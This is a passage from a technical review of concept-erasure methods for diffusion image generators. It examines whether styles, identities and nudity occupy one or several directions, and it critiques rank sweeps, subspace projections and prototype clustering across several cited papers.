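An edit can also remove a concept without changing how the model represents its appearance. If the edit gives "riot" the same keys and values as "picnic", a prompt for a riot produces a picnic, even if the model could still generate a riot from other inputs.

For a single word vector, a rank-one edit can always do this. Let t be the vector for "riot", and let v be the output that the layer gives for "picnic". Define

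ΔW = (v − Wt)tᵀ / ‖t‖²

Since tᵀt = ‖t‖², the edited layer gives (W + ΔW)t = Wt + (v − Wt) = v. This algebra holds for every t and every v, even if pictures of riots vary in a thousand dimensions, so we can't infer anything about the concept from the success of such an edit.

The edit changes the output for any other input x in proportion to x·t. Words whose vectors are perpendicular to the vector for "riot" keep their old output, while the outputs for words with similar vectors also change. The text encoder gives "riot" a somewhat different vector in each sentence, and "street violence" has different vectors again. Redirecting n phrasings exactly may take up to n input directions. That number depends on how prompts describe a riot, so it doesn't measure how many ways a riot can look.

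Several erasure methods edit this link by design. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of image generators that need only a few steps, UCE edits cross-attention in older Stable Diffusion models and the first layers that process the text in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The matrices that UCE edits receive only text, so the rank of the change is not directly connected to the dimensions of the image.

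SuPLoRA, the method introduced in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, shows that an edit's rank can be a misleading measure of a concept's dimension. It groups the concepts to be erased into broader categories and trains one LoRA for each category. All thirty celebrities on its list fall under "person" and share a single LoRA. Training directly reduces the attention weights that connect a celebrity's name with the part of the image where the celebrity appears.

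The method fixes the input side of each LoRA, A, in advance and trains only the output side. The input directions are perpendicular to the text embeddings of the broader category, such as "person". If an input x lies entirely in the category's subspace, Ax = 0, so the edit adds nothing and the model can still draw an ordinary person.

The earlier figures of 89.79% for one direction and 98.01% for three are shares of the matrix that supplies these input directions. They don't measure how much of a particular celebrity's face or a particular bird species one direction captures.

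This rank hardly affected removal. A classifier still recognised the erased concepts in 5.78% of images at rank 1, 5.83% at rank 5 and 6.66% at rank 9. By the argument from rank, the result at rank 1 would mean that thirty different faces share one dimension, which is not credible. A final step merges the LoRAs for all the categories into one set of weights, which may have a higher rank, but those weights are still trained to reproduce the low-rank edits.

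Another of their tests undermines the argument further. They filled the input side with random directions, froze it and trained only the output side. The classifier recognised 5.42% of the erased celebrities and 2.16% of the erased objects, compared with 5.41% and 2.08% for the carefully chosen directions. If random input directions work about as well, the input directions of a successful edit need not be related to the concept's direction.

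The test prompts all had the form "a photo of the" followed by the name of the erased concept, which is the easiest case for a method that breaks the link between the name and the concept. SPM's result on nudity is harder to explain by a broken link. Many I2P prompts don't mention nudity, so an edit that redirected only the word "nudity" would have missed them. The 85.3% reduction suggests that SPM affected something that many phrasings share. But SPM edits many layers, so the shared content could still have several dimensions.

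### What a convincing rank sweep would need

A rank sweep compares the same kind of edit trained at several ranks. To provide evidence about dimension, it has to start at rank 1 and include concepts that plausibly differ in complexity, such as a cartoon character, an artist's style and violence. It also has to repeat each run with different random seeds, because results can differ more between two runs at the same rank than between neighbouring ranks.

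To compare ranks fairly, a researcher can adjust the strength of each edit until similar concepts degrade by the same amount, then measure how much of the target concept remains. Otherwise, a higher rank may appear to remove more of the target just because it disturbs the model more. FID on everyday captions can miss damage to similar concepts.

The test prompts should also use phrasings not used in training, including descriptions that don't name the concept. If rank 4 beats rank 1 on the training phrases but not on new ones, the extra dimensions have probably captured wording.

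Two further comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. One is to run the sweep with the edit in a single layer as well as in all of them. If rank 1 is enough across 32 matrices but not in any one of them, the edits in different layers are probably removing different parts of the concept, as in the two-layer example. The other is to treat an arbitrary group, such as accordions, yurts and giant pandas, as one concept. A method that erases this group equally well at rank 1 can't be used to count dimensions.

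Many recent papers set the rank in advance. *DyME* (2025) uses rank 8 for every concept unless it states otherwise, and *TRACE* (2025) recommends a small rank, such as 4 or even 1, to limit the edit's capacity and its interference with other concepts. These ranks are design choices, so they don't measure a concept's dimension.

*UnHype* (2026) comes closer to a proper sweep. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the LoRA's weights, and varies the rank while removing ten classes of object. Performance was stable at every rank tested. The lowest total accuracy on the removed classes was 0.04, at rank 9. The CLIP score on everyday captions, a measure of damage to the rest of the model, stayed at about 30.6 throughout, but it reveals little about damage to similar objects. A hypernetwork can also generate different weights for different inputs, so a low rank restricts the whole system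 less than it restricts one fixed LoRA.

The SuPLoRA sweep covers ranks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and dozens of concepts. Three directions preserved the model's ability to draw people and birds in general better than one did, and adding more made little difference. Removal stayed about the same throughout. A sweep should look for this kind of leveling off, but here it appears in preservation rather than removal, so it doesn't show how many dimensions any of the erased concepts has.

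## Do an artist's style and a person's identity need several directions?

An artist's style or a person's identity has a single name but appears in very different pictures. Van Gogh painted night skies, sunflowers and portraits, and a face changes with age, lighting and make-up. One direction is enough only if the model represents what an artist's paintings, or pictures of a person, have in common in the same way each time. One set of experiments suggests that it does for Van Gogh's style, but the same researchers eventually added a direction for each further painting.

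### Removing one direction for Van Gogh

*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 through its text embeddings. Its method, SAFER, encodes prompts that all mention a concept but otherwise differ, such as "a painting of a boat inspired by the style of Van Gogh", then stacks the vectors and applies SVD. For Monet's style and for airplanes, the first singular direction explained far more variance than the second.

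An artist's name may not capture everything about their style, so SAFER can replace the name with a learned word. Textual inversion adjusts the vector for a made-up word until prompts containing it reproduce a reference image, such as a Van Gogh painting. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

Chen and colleagues tested the directions by removing them one at a time. To remove the j-th singular direction, u_j, they multiplied the prompt's embedding by I − u_ju_jᵀ and then generated a picture. Removing the first direction left no visible trace of Van Gogh's style and kept the main object. Removing the second or a later direction instead left the style in place to varying degrees. They also added the style to prompts for a sunflower and a village that named no artist, by multiplying the embedding by I + λu₁u₁ᵀ. As λ increased, the pictures showed more swirling brushstrokes and bolder colour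 contrasts.

This is good evidence that the first direction has a large influence on the style. It doesn't show that the other directions have no influence, because Chen and colleagues removed each one on its own. If the second direction carried a smaller part of the style, removing it alone would change little while the first was still there. A better test would be to remove the first direction, look for prompts that still produce the style, and check whether also removing the second makes a difference.

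### What the derivation assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a single direction. They write the embedding of prompt i as

e_i = α_i·v + o_i + κ_i

where v is a vector for the concept, α_i is its strength in that prompt, o_i comes from the object in the picture and κ_i is everything else. They assume that o_i and κ_i average to zero and vary independently from prompt to prompt. From this they conclude that the expected contributions of o and κ to the covariance are zero. Only the term in vvᵀ remains, which has rank one, so the embeddings should lie close to a single line.

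The conclusion doesn't follow. A zero mean and independence cancel the products of different terms, but not the product of a term with itself. If the object component is +3 in half of the prompts and −3 in the other half, its mean is 0 but its mean square is 9. With the N embeddings as the rows of a matrix X, the assumptions actually give

E[XᵀX]/N = E[α²]·vvᵀ + C_o + C_κ

where C_o and C_κ are the covariance matrices of the other two components. The first singular direction is close to v only if the concept's term is much larger than the rest. Take v = (2, 0, 0) with α = 1 in every prompt, and let the object component be ±3 along the second axis. The concept contributes 4 and the object contributes 9, so SVD ranks the object's direction first.

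The formula also assumes a single concept vector, so the derivation can't show that a style has only one direction. If Van Gogh's style needed a second vector w, whose strength varied separately, w would have to be counted in the unexplained remainder κ.

The variance figures don't answer the question either. As with CASE, the leading direction may mostly reflect what all the prompts share, such as the idea of a painting in somebody's style. Centring the data would remove this shared part, but it would also remove αv if α is about the same in every prompt.

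### One direction per painting

After edits with SPM or MACE, prompts that named Van Gogh no longer produced his style, but a prompt for "Starry Night" still did. Chen and colleagues argue that his paintings cover several styles and that one direction can't capture them all, so they added more.

SAFER therefore expands its subspace painting by painting. It learns a word from the first painting and finds its direction u₁. For each further painting, it uses a vision network to measure the cosine similarity to the first one. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, SAFER learns a word from that painting too, finds its direction and adds it to the projection:

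P = (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − u₂u₂ᵀ)…

It then multiplies the cross-attention weights by P, which makes the change permanent.

The threshold keeps paintings that resemble the first one and excludes those that differ most. This is odd given the aim, because the excluded paintings should add the most new information about a varied style. The threshold may still help keep out unrepresentative works.

Multiplying the projections also removes less than the whole subspace unless the directions are perpendicular or identical. For example, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) span the plane, so removing the whole subspace would reduce the vector (1, 0) to zero. The product first removes the component along u₂, which leaves (0.64, −0.48), and then the component along u₁, which leaves (0, −0.48), a vector almost half the original length.

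An experiment on Monet compares three versions of the method. The version that used only Monet's name failed to remove his style from prompts that referred to his water lilies or to *Impression, Sunrise*, even when a prompt contained both his name and "water lily". A direction learned from *Water Lilies* removed the style from that prompt but left traces of it in the pictures for *Impression, Sunrise*. Directions from several paintings left no visible traces in either case.

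The result suggests that Monet's style has several directions, but the added directions may instead remove individual paintings rather than further parts of a common style. A word learned from a single painting is trained to reproduce the pond and the lilies as well as the brushwork, so its direction may partly represent that picture's subject. A famous title may also be tied to one particular painting that appeared many times in the training data. Learning one word from many paintings with different subjects would help separate the two explanations, as would testing the edited model on photographs of ponds and sunrises.

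### Measuring what is left of a style

The table gives the style scores from the SAFER experiments. Each score is the similarity between a generated picture and the real work most similar to it, averaged over all generated pictures. The first number is for the target artist, where lower is better, and the second is for other styles, where higher is better. Concept Ablation retrains a model to treat the target as something more general.

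| | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| SAFER | 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.63 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 0.45 |
| MACE | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.32 |
| SPM | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.62 |
| UCE | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.72 |

SAFER has the lowest target score for all three artists, although its lead over MACE for Monet is only 0.01. Removing Van Gogh lowered the score for other styles from 0.68 to 0.48, so the removed directions must contain much that Van Gogh shares with other artists. Chen and colleagues describe the effect on other styles as minimal, which is fair for Monet but not for Van Gogh. The table doesn't include SAFER with one direction, so we can't tell from it how much the extra directions contribute.

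The scores come from the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), a vision network trained on paintings labelled by artist. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) tested it on 1,799 works by 91 artists. For 23 of them, the median similarity among the artist's own works was lower than the median similarity to some other artist's works. Delacroix's works scored closer to Goya's than to one another, and Levitan's scored closer to those of Shishkin, another Russian landscape painter. Each artist's sample is small, and only two of the 23 cases are clear individually, but the total stayed near 22 when Frochte resampled the works. Unsupervised clustering also tended to group the paintings by tradition, such as Cubism or the Italian Renaissance.

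If the descriptor can barely separate two artists from the same tradition, it can't reliably show whether an edit removed one artist's style or the tradition they share. Three other vision networks had the same problem, so switching to one of them would not solve it.

Artists may be easier to separate inside an image generator. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) finds that artists form separate clusters in the activations of a denoiser's narrowest layer at all four noise levels tested. These clusters make artists easy to detect, but each can still extend in many directions.

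### The space of all styles

In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how styles vary across artists. They generated thousands of images from one prompt, used PCA to find the main directions of variation in the images' CLIP embeddings, and trained a rank-one LoRA to move images along each direction. Unlike the earlier Concept Sliders, this method doesn't require anyone to name the attribute in advance.

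They split "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 such sliders in SDXL-DMD. To test how much of the model's range these covered, they generated pictures with three random sliders at a time and compared them with pictures prompted with the names of 4,388 artists. Ten sliders matched the FID of 64 Concept Sliders made by hand. Adding more improved the result, but the gains were small after about 40.

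By the counting rule, 4,388 alternatives could span up to 4,387 dimensions. A levelling off near 40 fits with styles being combinations of far fewer attributes, such as palette and stroke. But because FID compares whole sets of images, the sliders could miss many individual artists and still score well. Gandikota and colleagues note that the directions may not match real artists one to one.

The 40 dimensions describe the differences between styles. A particular style could still be a single point among them, with one value for each slider. But Van Gogh's style itself varies. Gandikota and colleagues made separate sliders for "Van Gogh art", and different combinations turned the same dog into visibly different pictures in his style. The prompt "person" gave more variation than "Van Gogh art". Like the directions that Skierś and colleagues found for "dog", these sliders don't identify what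 the pictures have in common, which here is Van Gogh's style.

### Sixty-five thousand faces

The distinction between a space and a point in it also applies to people. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 65,000 times, each time on ten synthetic pictures of one person. Each run produced a rank-one LoRA with about 100,000 weights in total across the cross-attention matrices it edited. They treated each LoRA's weights as one point and applied PCA to all the points to map a space of faces, which they called weights2weights.

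Attributes such as gender or narrow eyes had roughly linear directions in this space. Each direction came from a linear classifier trained on the weights of people with and without the attribute, using the first 1,000 principal components. Adding a multiple of the direction to a person's weights gave a new model that drew the same person with that attribute changed. Narrowing people's eyes this way gave a similarity of 0.72 between the faces before and after, compared with 0.53 for a Concept Slider.

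The direction for "goatee" depended on the number of components. With only 100, it seemed to rely on skin colour, and with 10,000 it could also change eye colour or clothes. The main PCA directions also mixed attributes. The first combined age, hair colour and hairstyle.

Recovering a particular face took many more components. Dravid and colleagues started from a single photograph and searched for the point in the space that best reproduced it. With 1,000 components, the model did not generate a consistent person. With 10,000, it did, and the faces had a similarity of 0.64 to the original, close to the 0.69 from ordinary fine-tuning on several pictures. With 20,000, the model began to copy the photograph itself.

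The 10,000 PCA components also capture accidental differences that fine-tuning leaves in the weights, so their number isn't a reliable measure of the dimension of human faces. But even as a rough estimate, it suggests that faces vary in many ways and that a few directions aren't enough to distinguish everyone.

### One person is a point

A person with a fixed appearance is a single point in the space of faces, and one direction leads from the average face to that point, however many coordinates it has. Erasing a person therefore doesn't necessarily take thousands of directions.

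Suppose faces have three coordinates, with the average face at (0, 0, 0):

| | Before | After removing A's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | (4, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Person B, similar to A | (4, 3, 0) | (1.44, 3, −1.92) |
| Person C, unrelated to A | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 0) |

A's direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Projecting it out turns A into the average face and leaves C unchanged, but it changes B considerably. How often this happens depends partly on the number of dimensions. If faces varied equally in all of 10,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random people would typically be about 0.01, and removing one person would hardly affect another. Real faces vary much more in some directions than in others, so people's directions overlap more than that.

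Removing one person's identity would still do the most damage to the faces of people who look like them. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) uses the similarity of generated portraits to choose the people most likely to be affected. Its pairs include Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Several of the methods it compares noticeably changed the lookalike's face when they removed the target.

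Treating a person as one point also depends on how the researchers prepared the data. Dravid and colleagues treated each look as a separate identity because photographs of the same celebrity can differ greatly. The 100 people they held out for testing accounted for about 1,000 models, or ten per person. A real person is therefore more like a small cluster of points. One direction may lead to the centre of the cluster, while others describe how the person's looks vary, as with the presence and variety of violence. The roughly nine directions that Gong and colleagues found for Ariana Grande probably describe such variation.

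### Three vectors for one narrow concept

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) instead looked for the number of directions among the word vectors that make a model draw a concept. They studied what they call narrow concepts, such as Elon Musk, Grumpy Cat or the English springer spaniel. Different learned vectors for the same concept could have cosine similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4. Erasing one vector also disabled others whose similarity to it was above about 0.6, but not less similar ones.

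They then used an existing method, STEREO, to erase two or three of these distant vectors together. The stress test CCE still succeeded in 85.32% of cases on average after they erased two vectors, but in only 3.21% after they erased three. This is one of the clearest results in favour of several directions.

Three vectors were enough to suppress the concept in this test, but that doesn't mean the concept has exactly three dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues found that, from three vectors on, the cosine similarity between further vectors and the subspace spanned by the earlier ones exceeded 0.6 on average. That is far above chance, since a random vector of 768 numbers would have a similarity of about 0.06 to a three-dimensional subspace. But at a similarity of 0.6, only 36% of a vector's squared length lies inside the subspace, so the three vectors don't contain everything that produces the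 concept.

They also found a single vector as close as possible to all three. Erasing it disabled all of them but gave no protection in the stress tests. One would expect an average to disable all three, as in the earlier example of a concept with two unrelated forms. If three unit vectors have pairwise similarities of 0.35, their average has a similarity of about 0.75 to each, which is above the 0.6 threshold.

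SuMa (Subspace Mapping) uses the distant vectors as a target subspace. It builds a reference subspace from vectors at an early stage of learning, when the vector for Grumpy Cat still produces a generic cat. It then adjusts the cross-attention weights so that their outputs for the target vectors lie in the reference subspace. A second term keeps the outputs for the reference vectors unchanged. Mapping the target to something nearby requires a smaller change than pushing it away, but the edit fails if the two subspaces are too close. Taking the reference vectors from step 70 instead of step 50 raised the stress test's success rate for identities from 9% to 67%.

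This subspace loss is only half of the method. The other half is the loss from Concept Ablation, which trains the noise prediction for "Grumpy Cat" to match the one for "cat". An ablation in *SuMa* compares the stress test's success rate with and without it:

| Concept | Subspace loss alone | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| David Beckham | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Adam Lambert | 0.57 | 0.05 |
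| Van Gogh's style | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| R2D2 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Grumpy Cat | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| English springer | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Golf ball | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Garbage truck | 0.29 | 0.03 |

With the subspace loss alone, the average rate is 66% for the three people and 38% for the six characters, animals and objects. Van Gogh's style has the highest rate. Identity and style may occupy more directions than the target subspace contains. Alternatively, much of the model's information about them may lie outside the part that reads the text, in which case editing the text's keys and values can't remove it, no matter how many directions the edit covers.

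After the subspace edit, the vectors that still produced a person worked only in the edited model, not in the original. This fits the second explanation, because it suggests that the edit moved the link between text and face but left the model's representation of the face in place. Nguyen and colleagues saw this only for identities, so it does not explain the result for Van Gogh. They also used different classifiers for faces, styles, characters and objects, which makes small differences between the groups unreliable.

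With both losses, identities had a success rate of 9% and an FID of 17.94, close to the unedited model's 17.04. STEREO had a lower success rate, 2%, but a higher FID, 26.33. For Van Gogh, the success rate was 5% and the FID 17.18 with both losses, compared with 0% and 28.04 for STEREO. Mapping one small subspace to another thus removed most of the concept with little damage to everyday images.

### A name, a likeness and a body of work

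Researchers who erase "Elon Musk" from a diffusion model may want to stop his name from producing his face, or to stop any input from producing it. The first goal is much easier. When Nguyen and colleagues tested prompts containing his name, he was recognisable in 3% of images after erasure with Concept Ablation and in none after erasure with MACE. On the CCE stress test, he was recognisable in 77% and 87% of images, respectively.

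A name needs few directions because it enters the model through a few word vectors. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* finds that the signal for Elon Musk is concentrated on the words of his name and low on words for style or composition. One direction is always enough to redirect a single word vector, which follows from the algebra of rank-one edits.

But people can refer to the same thing with different words, and this matters for ordinary objects too. In tests by Chen and colleagues, UCE reduced recognition of automobiles to 4.7% when the prompt used that word, but synonyms still produced them in 37.3% of cases. SAFER's figures were 10.4% and 12.1%, so it was less effective against the original word but removed the underlying concept much better.

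Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, call a keyword a "narrow point estimate" of a concept. To erase ten celebrities at once, they replaced each name with 20 prompts that put the person in everyday situations, such as smiling or waving. A vision-language model rated how closely the resulting images resembled each celebrity. With ESD, resemblance to the targets fell from 11.8% to 5.5%, while resemblance to 15 other celebrities rose from 31.7% to 46.2%. With UCE and five prompts per person, resemblance to the targets fell from 4.5% to 2.8%, but resemblance to the other celebrities also fell, from 31.4% to 24.4%.

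All of these prompts still contain the name, so the improvement comes from more varied situations rather than more ways to refer to the person. Pham and colleagues also tested prompts for the video game character Mario that leave out his name. After one erasure method, his resemblance score was 12.7% on the full test set and 38.1% on the prompts without his name. Training with varied prompts lowered the score on the prompts without his name only to 33.8%.

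Some portrait generators don't need a person's name. In the systems that *IREU* (2026) studies, the user supplies photographs, and an image encoder turns them into vectors that determine the face. Redirecting the person's name would have no effect, so the method retrains the encoder. *PIU* (2026) works with a generator that takes a face-recognition embedding as its input. A person is nearly a single point in that embedding space, because the recognition network learned to give different photographs of the same person similar vectors. But the network may ignore features that people use to recognise a face, so the researchers checked their results with a second recognition network.

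An artist's name is an even less reliable guide to their style. Frochte prompted FLUX.1 dev for pictures "by" 15 artists and checked which of the 91 artists in the collection each picture resembled most. The closest match was the named artist in 56% of pictures for the Japanese printmaker Sharaku, but in less than 3% for Van Gogh and Monet. For the American painter Frederic Church it was 26%, though he was among the five closest artists in 88% of pictures. A subspace taken from Church's name in this model might therefore describe the Hudson River School, the group of landscape painters he belonged to, more than his own style.

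Measurements that start from names can also make styles look simpler than they are. A clustering method discussed in the next section assigns one prototype, or typical vector, to a style and two to a character. Yet after the subspace edits in CASE, the target still appeared in 20.7% of images for styles and 10.2% for celebrities, so styles were harder to remove.

An artist's body of work includes individual paintings as well as the style they share. If an artist's estate only wants to prevent imitations with new subjects, removing one direction for the style may be enough. If it also wants to prevent copies of *The Starry Night*, the edit has to remove what the model has memorized of that painting, including its village and moon. The number of directions could then grow with the number of famous paintings, even if the style itself had only one.

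## Is nudity one concept or several?

"Nudity" is a less clearly defined target for removal than a named painter's style or a celebrity's face. It covers life drawings, beach photographs and pornography, and people disagree about whether it covers a bare chest. Two papers report seemingly incompatible results on how many directions it needs. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu et al., 2026) removes sexual content with 16 prototype vectors, whereas *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) detects nudity almost perfectly with a single learned feature. Part of the conflict comes from differences in what each group measured and where it drew the concept's boundary.

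### Sixteen prototypes for "sexual"

Cai and colleagues distinguish narrow concepts, such as Pikachu or Elon Musk, from broad ones, such as sexual or violent content. They argue that a broad concept can appear in many ways and that methods built on one direction remove only the most obvious forms. In their examples of violence, two earlier methods suppressed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots.

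To find the forms of a concept, they wrote 400 prompts that include it and paired each with a prompt that keeps the setting but drops the concept. One pair describes a couple in a dressing room, first as an "artistic nude silhouette" and then in "casual clothing". Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated four images for each prompt, using the same four seeds for both prompts in a pair, and CLIP's image encoder turned each image into a vector. They subtracted each of the four vectors without the concept from each of the four with it, which gives 16 differences per pair and 6,400 per concept. Only four of the 16 compare images with the same seed, so the other 12 also contain accidental differences in layout.

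Next, they grouped the differences with k-means clustering. This algorithm starts from K centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving. The final centres are the prototypes. Each is in effect a steering vector averaged over one group of similar differences instead of all of them.

The generator can't use CLIP image vectors directly. For each prototype, Cai and colleagues therefore trained a short sequence of made-up word vectors to point in the same direction once CLIP's text encoder had processed them. During generation, the program finds the prototype p that is most similar to the user's prompt. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the noise prediction becomes

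ε(z) + α[ε(z, prompt) − ε(z)] − β[ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

where ε(z) is the prediction without any text. The α term is the usual guidance toward the prompt, and the β term pushes the image away from the prototype. If no prototype is similar enough, the program leaves out the β term.

Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes for each unsafe concept, two for each character, such as Snoopy, and one for each artist's style. They chose each number by how broad they thought the concept was, so the numbers aren't evidence that sexual content is more varied than Van Gogh's style. One prototype may be too few for a style. When they removed several styles, pictures in those styles changed by 0.44 on LPIPS, less than with four of the five competing methods. Pictures in other styles changed by 0.18, the smallest side effect of any method.

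### Results by category

On I2P, Cai and colleagues pooled 16 prototypes for each of the seven categories, or 112 in total. The table gives the share of images that Q16 flagged as inappropriate. TRCE retrains the model to redirect harmful prompts, and SAFREE moves the prompt's embedding away from a subspace of unsafe words.

| | Unedited | Prototypes | TRCE | SAFREE | AdaVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
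| Hate | 21.2% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 11.1% |
| Sexual | 54.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 17.5% |
| Violence | 40.1% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 9.6% | 12.7% |
| Overall | 35.6% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 8.8% | 10.0% |

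The prototypes have the lowest overall rate, but TRCE matches them on sexual content and does better on shocking content and illegal activity. A set of clusters is therefore enough for good removal, but evidently not required. The prototypes' lead over SAFREE may reflect an advantage of clusters over a subspace, but the two methods also intervene in different ways and with different strengths. In a separate test of image quality, FID was 45.1 with the prototypes, 36.3 with SAFREE and 48.7 with TRCE, so some of the lead over SAFREE may come from disturbing the model more.

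### Why the curve has a dip

Cai and colleagues tested prototype counts from 1 to 128, doubling each time, on the sexual prompts in I2P. From 1 to 16 prototypes, the NudeNet detection rate and the CLIP score both gradually fell, and erasure became markedly stronger at 16. With 32 or more, the CLIP score recovered much of its loss while suppression stayed competitive. Shocking content showed a similar pattern, with the recovery starting at around 32.

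The falling CLIP score is less worrying than it sounds, because these prompts often ask for sexual content, and a model that leaves it out will score lower even if it draws everything else perfectly.

The recovery is harder to explain. With more clusters, each prototype may describe one form more exactly, so pushing away from it would disturb less of the rest of the picture. Small clusters could also reflect quirks of particular prompts, which would make the push less relevant to sexual content and leave more of what the prompt requested in the image. Cai and colleagues recommend 16 clusters, but by their own description of the curve, 32 or 64 would be just as defensible. K-means can also produce different clusters from different starting centres, so a turning point at one value of K should be checked over several runs.

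The first half of the curve also doesn't prove that one direction is too few, because the prototypes decide when the program intervenes as well as which way it pushes. Suppose sexual content had 16 perpendicular forms of equal length. Their average would have a cosine similarity of 1/√16 = 0.25 to each form. With a threshold of 0.3, a single averaged prototype would never trigger a push, and the experiment would show almost no erasure even if pushing along the average would have worked. A fairer test would use all 16 prototypes to decide when to intervene but always push along their average. If that removed as much as the full method, the advantage of using 16 prototypes would come from recognising the prompts.

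### Clusters are not dimensions

Even a perfectly reliable count of clusters would not give the number of directions, as three made-up cases show:

| Arrangement of the differences | Clusters | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups at (2, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Groups at (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4) | 3 | 3 |
| One round cloud around (4, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |

The groups in the first row could be a bare shoulder, a bare chest and full nudity, which differ only in degree. K-means separates them because it groups points by distance. Training the word vectors uses only angle, so all three prototypes would have the same target. In the last row, a single cluster extends in every direction. K-means would also split that cluster into 16 pieces if the researcher requested 16, since it always returns the number of clusters requested.

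Sixteen prototypes can therefore span anywhere from one to 16 dimensions. Applying SVD to the 16 centres would show how many they span. This would be a more direct test than the sweep of the claim that sexual content needs several directions.

Cai and colleagues' method also selects one prototype per prompt, so each picture gets one correction from a list, rather than having a subspace of prototypes projected out. They pooled the seven categories because a prompt can be harmful in several ways, but a prompt that is both violent and sexual still gets a single prototype. In this respect the method resembles the category-specific safety vectors that Poppi and colleagues used, except that the program chooses the vector automatically. The correction is one fixed direction in CLIP's space, but the push in the noise prediction, ε(z, p) − ε(z), varies with the image and the step.

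A concept's breadth is separate from the number of clusters or directions it has. When Pham and colleagues call visual concepts "multi-dimensional", they mean that people can describe the same thing in many ways, such as "banana" and "a yellow fruit that monkeys love". A banana can have any number of descriptions and still occupy one direction. They also argue that a broad keyword corresponds to a large region that overlaps with its neighbours, so that erasing "man" damages "woman". A large region may cause a lot of entanglement, but we can't infer its dimension from its size.

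### What the sixteen prototypes contain

Cai and colleagues compared each "sexual" prototype with every word fragment in CLIP's vocabulary and labelled it by the closest matches:

| Group | Prototypes | Some of the closest words |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit female nudity | 4 | nude, topless, breast |
| Lingerie and swimwear | 3 | lingerie, garter, bikini |
| Men | 2 | shirtless, wrestlers, bearded |
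| Artistic and stylised | 4 | gothic, sculpted, photography |
| Other | 3 | pinup, curves, receptor |

The labels are approximate, because even the best match has a cosine similarity of only 0.23. One prototype in the last group has a similarity of 0.07 to its closest word, and Cai and colleagues treat this prototype as noise. They attribute another to dataset bias, since it matches the names of particular women.

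Only about six of the 16 clearly describe naked bodies, including one for sculpture and one for black-and-white nude photographs. Lingerie doesn't count, since it is clothing. Whatever the number 16 measures, it applies to "sexual" as these 400 prompts define it, and nudity is only part of that. Several of the remaining differences are in the medium, such as photography or sculpture, and presumably also distinguish clothed portraits from one another.

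### One feature that detects nudity

Xu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of SANA-Sprint, a diffusion transformer that can generate an image in one step. At each of 1,024 image positions, the autoencoder turns the layer's 1,152 numbers, x, into 18,432 features. Each feature is max(0, w·x + b), so it measures how far x lies along one direction, w, and is zero below a cut-off.

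They wrote a nude and a clothed prompt for each of 40 scenes and generated an image from each prompt with two seeds. They used half of the scenes to choose a feature and the other half to test it, with different prompt templates for each half. To make the test harder, they added 40 images of swimwear, sports clothing, close-ups of faces and bare limbs. Because generated images don't always match their prompts, people labelled each image by what it showed. After dropping uncertain cases, they had 77 images for choosing the feature and 118 for testing it, 35 nude and 83 not.

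A feature has a value at every position, so Xu and colleagues averaged its K highest values to get one score per image. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen nude image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-nude one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1. Feature 4867 separated the first set of images best out of all 18,432 features, and its AUROC on the test images was 0.980.

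The feature's AUROC of 0.980 leaves little room for confusion between nudity and swimwear. The 35 nude and 83 non-nude images form 2,905 pairs, and at that AUROC the feature ranks about 58 of them wrongly. Even if every mistake involved one of the 40 difficult images, the AUROC for separating the nude images from those 40 would still be about 0.96.

The choice of K hardly matters. The same feature performed best for K = 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, and its test score stayed between 0.979 and 0.980. The largest K averages the feature over the whole image. If the feature is zero almost everywhere outside the body, the extra positions lower every image's average without adding noise. A tiny nude figure in a crowd could still be a problem, because the image's average would be lower than if the figure were large.

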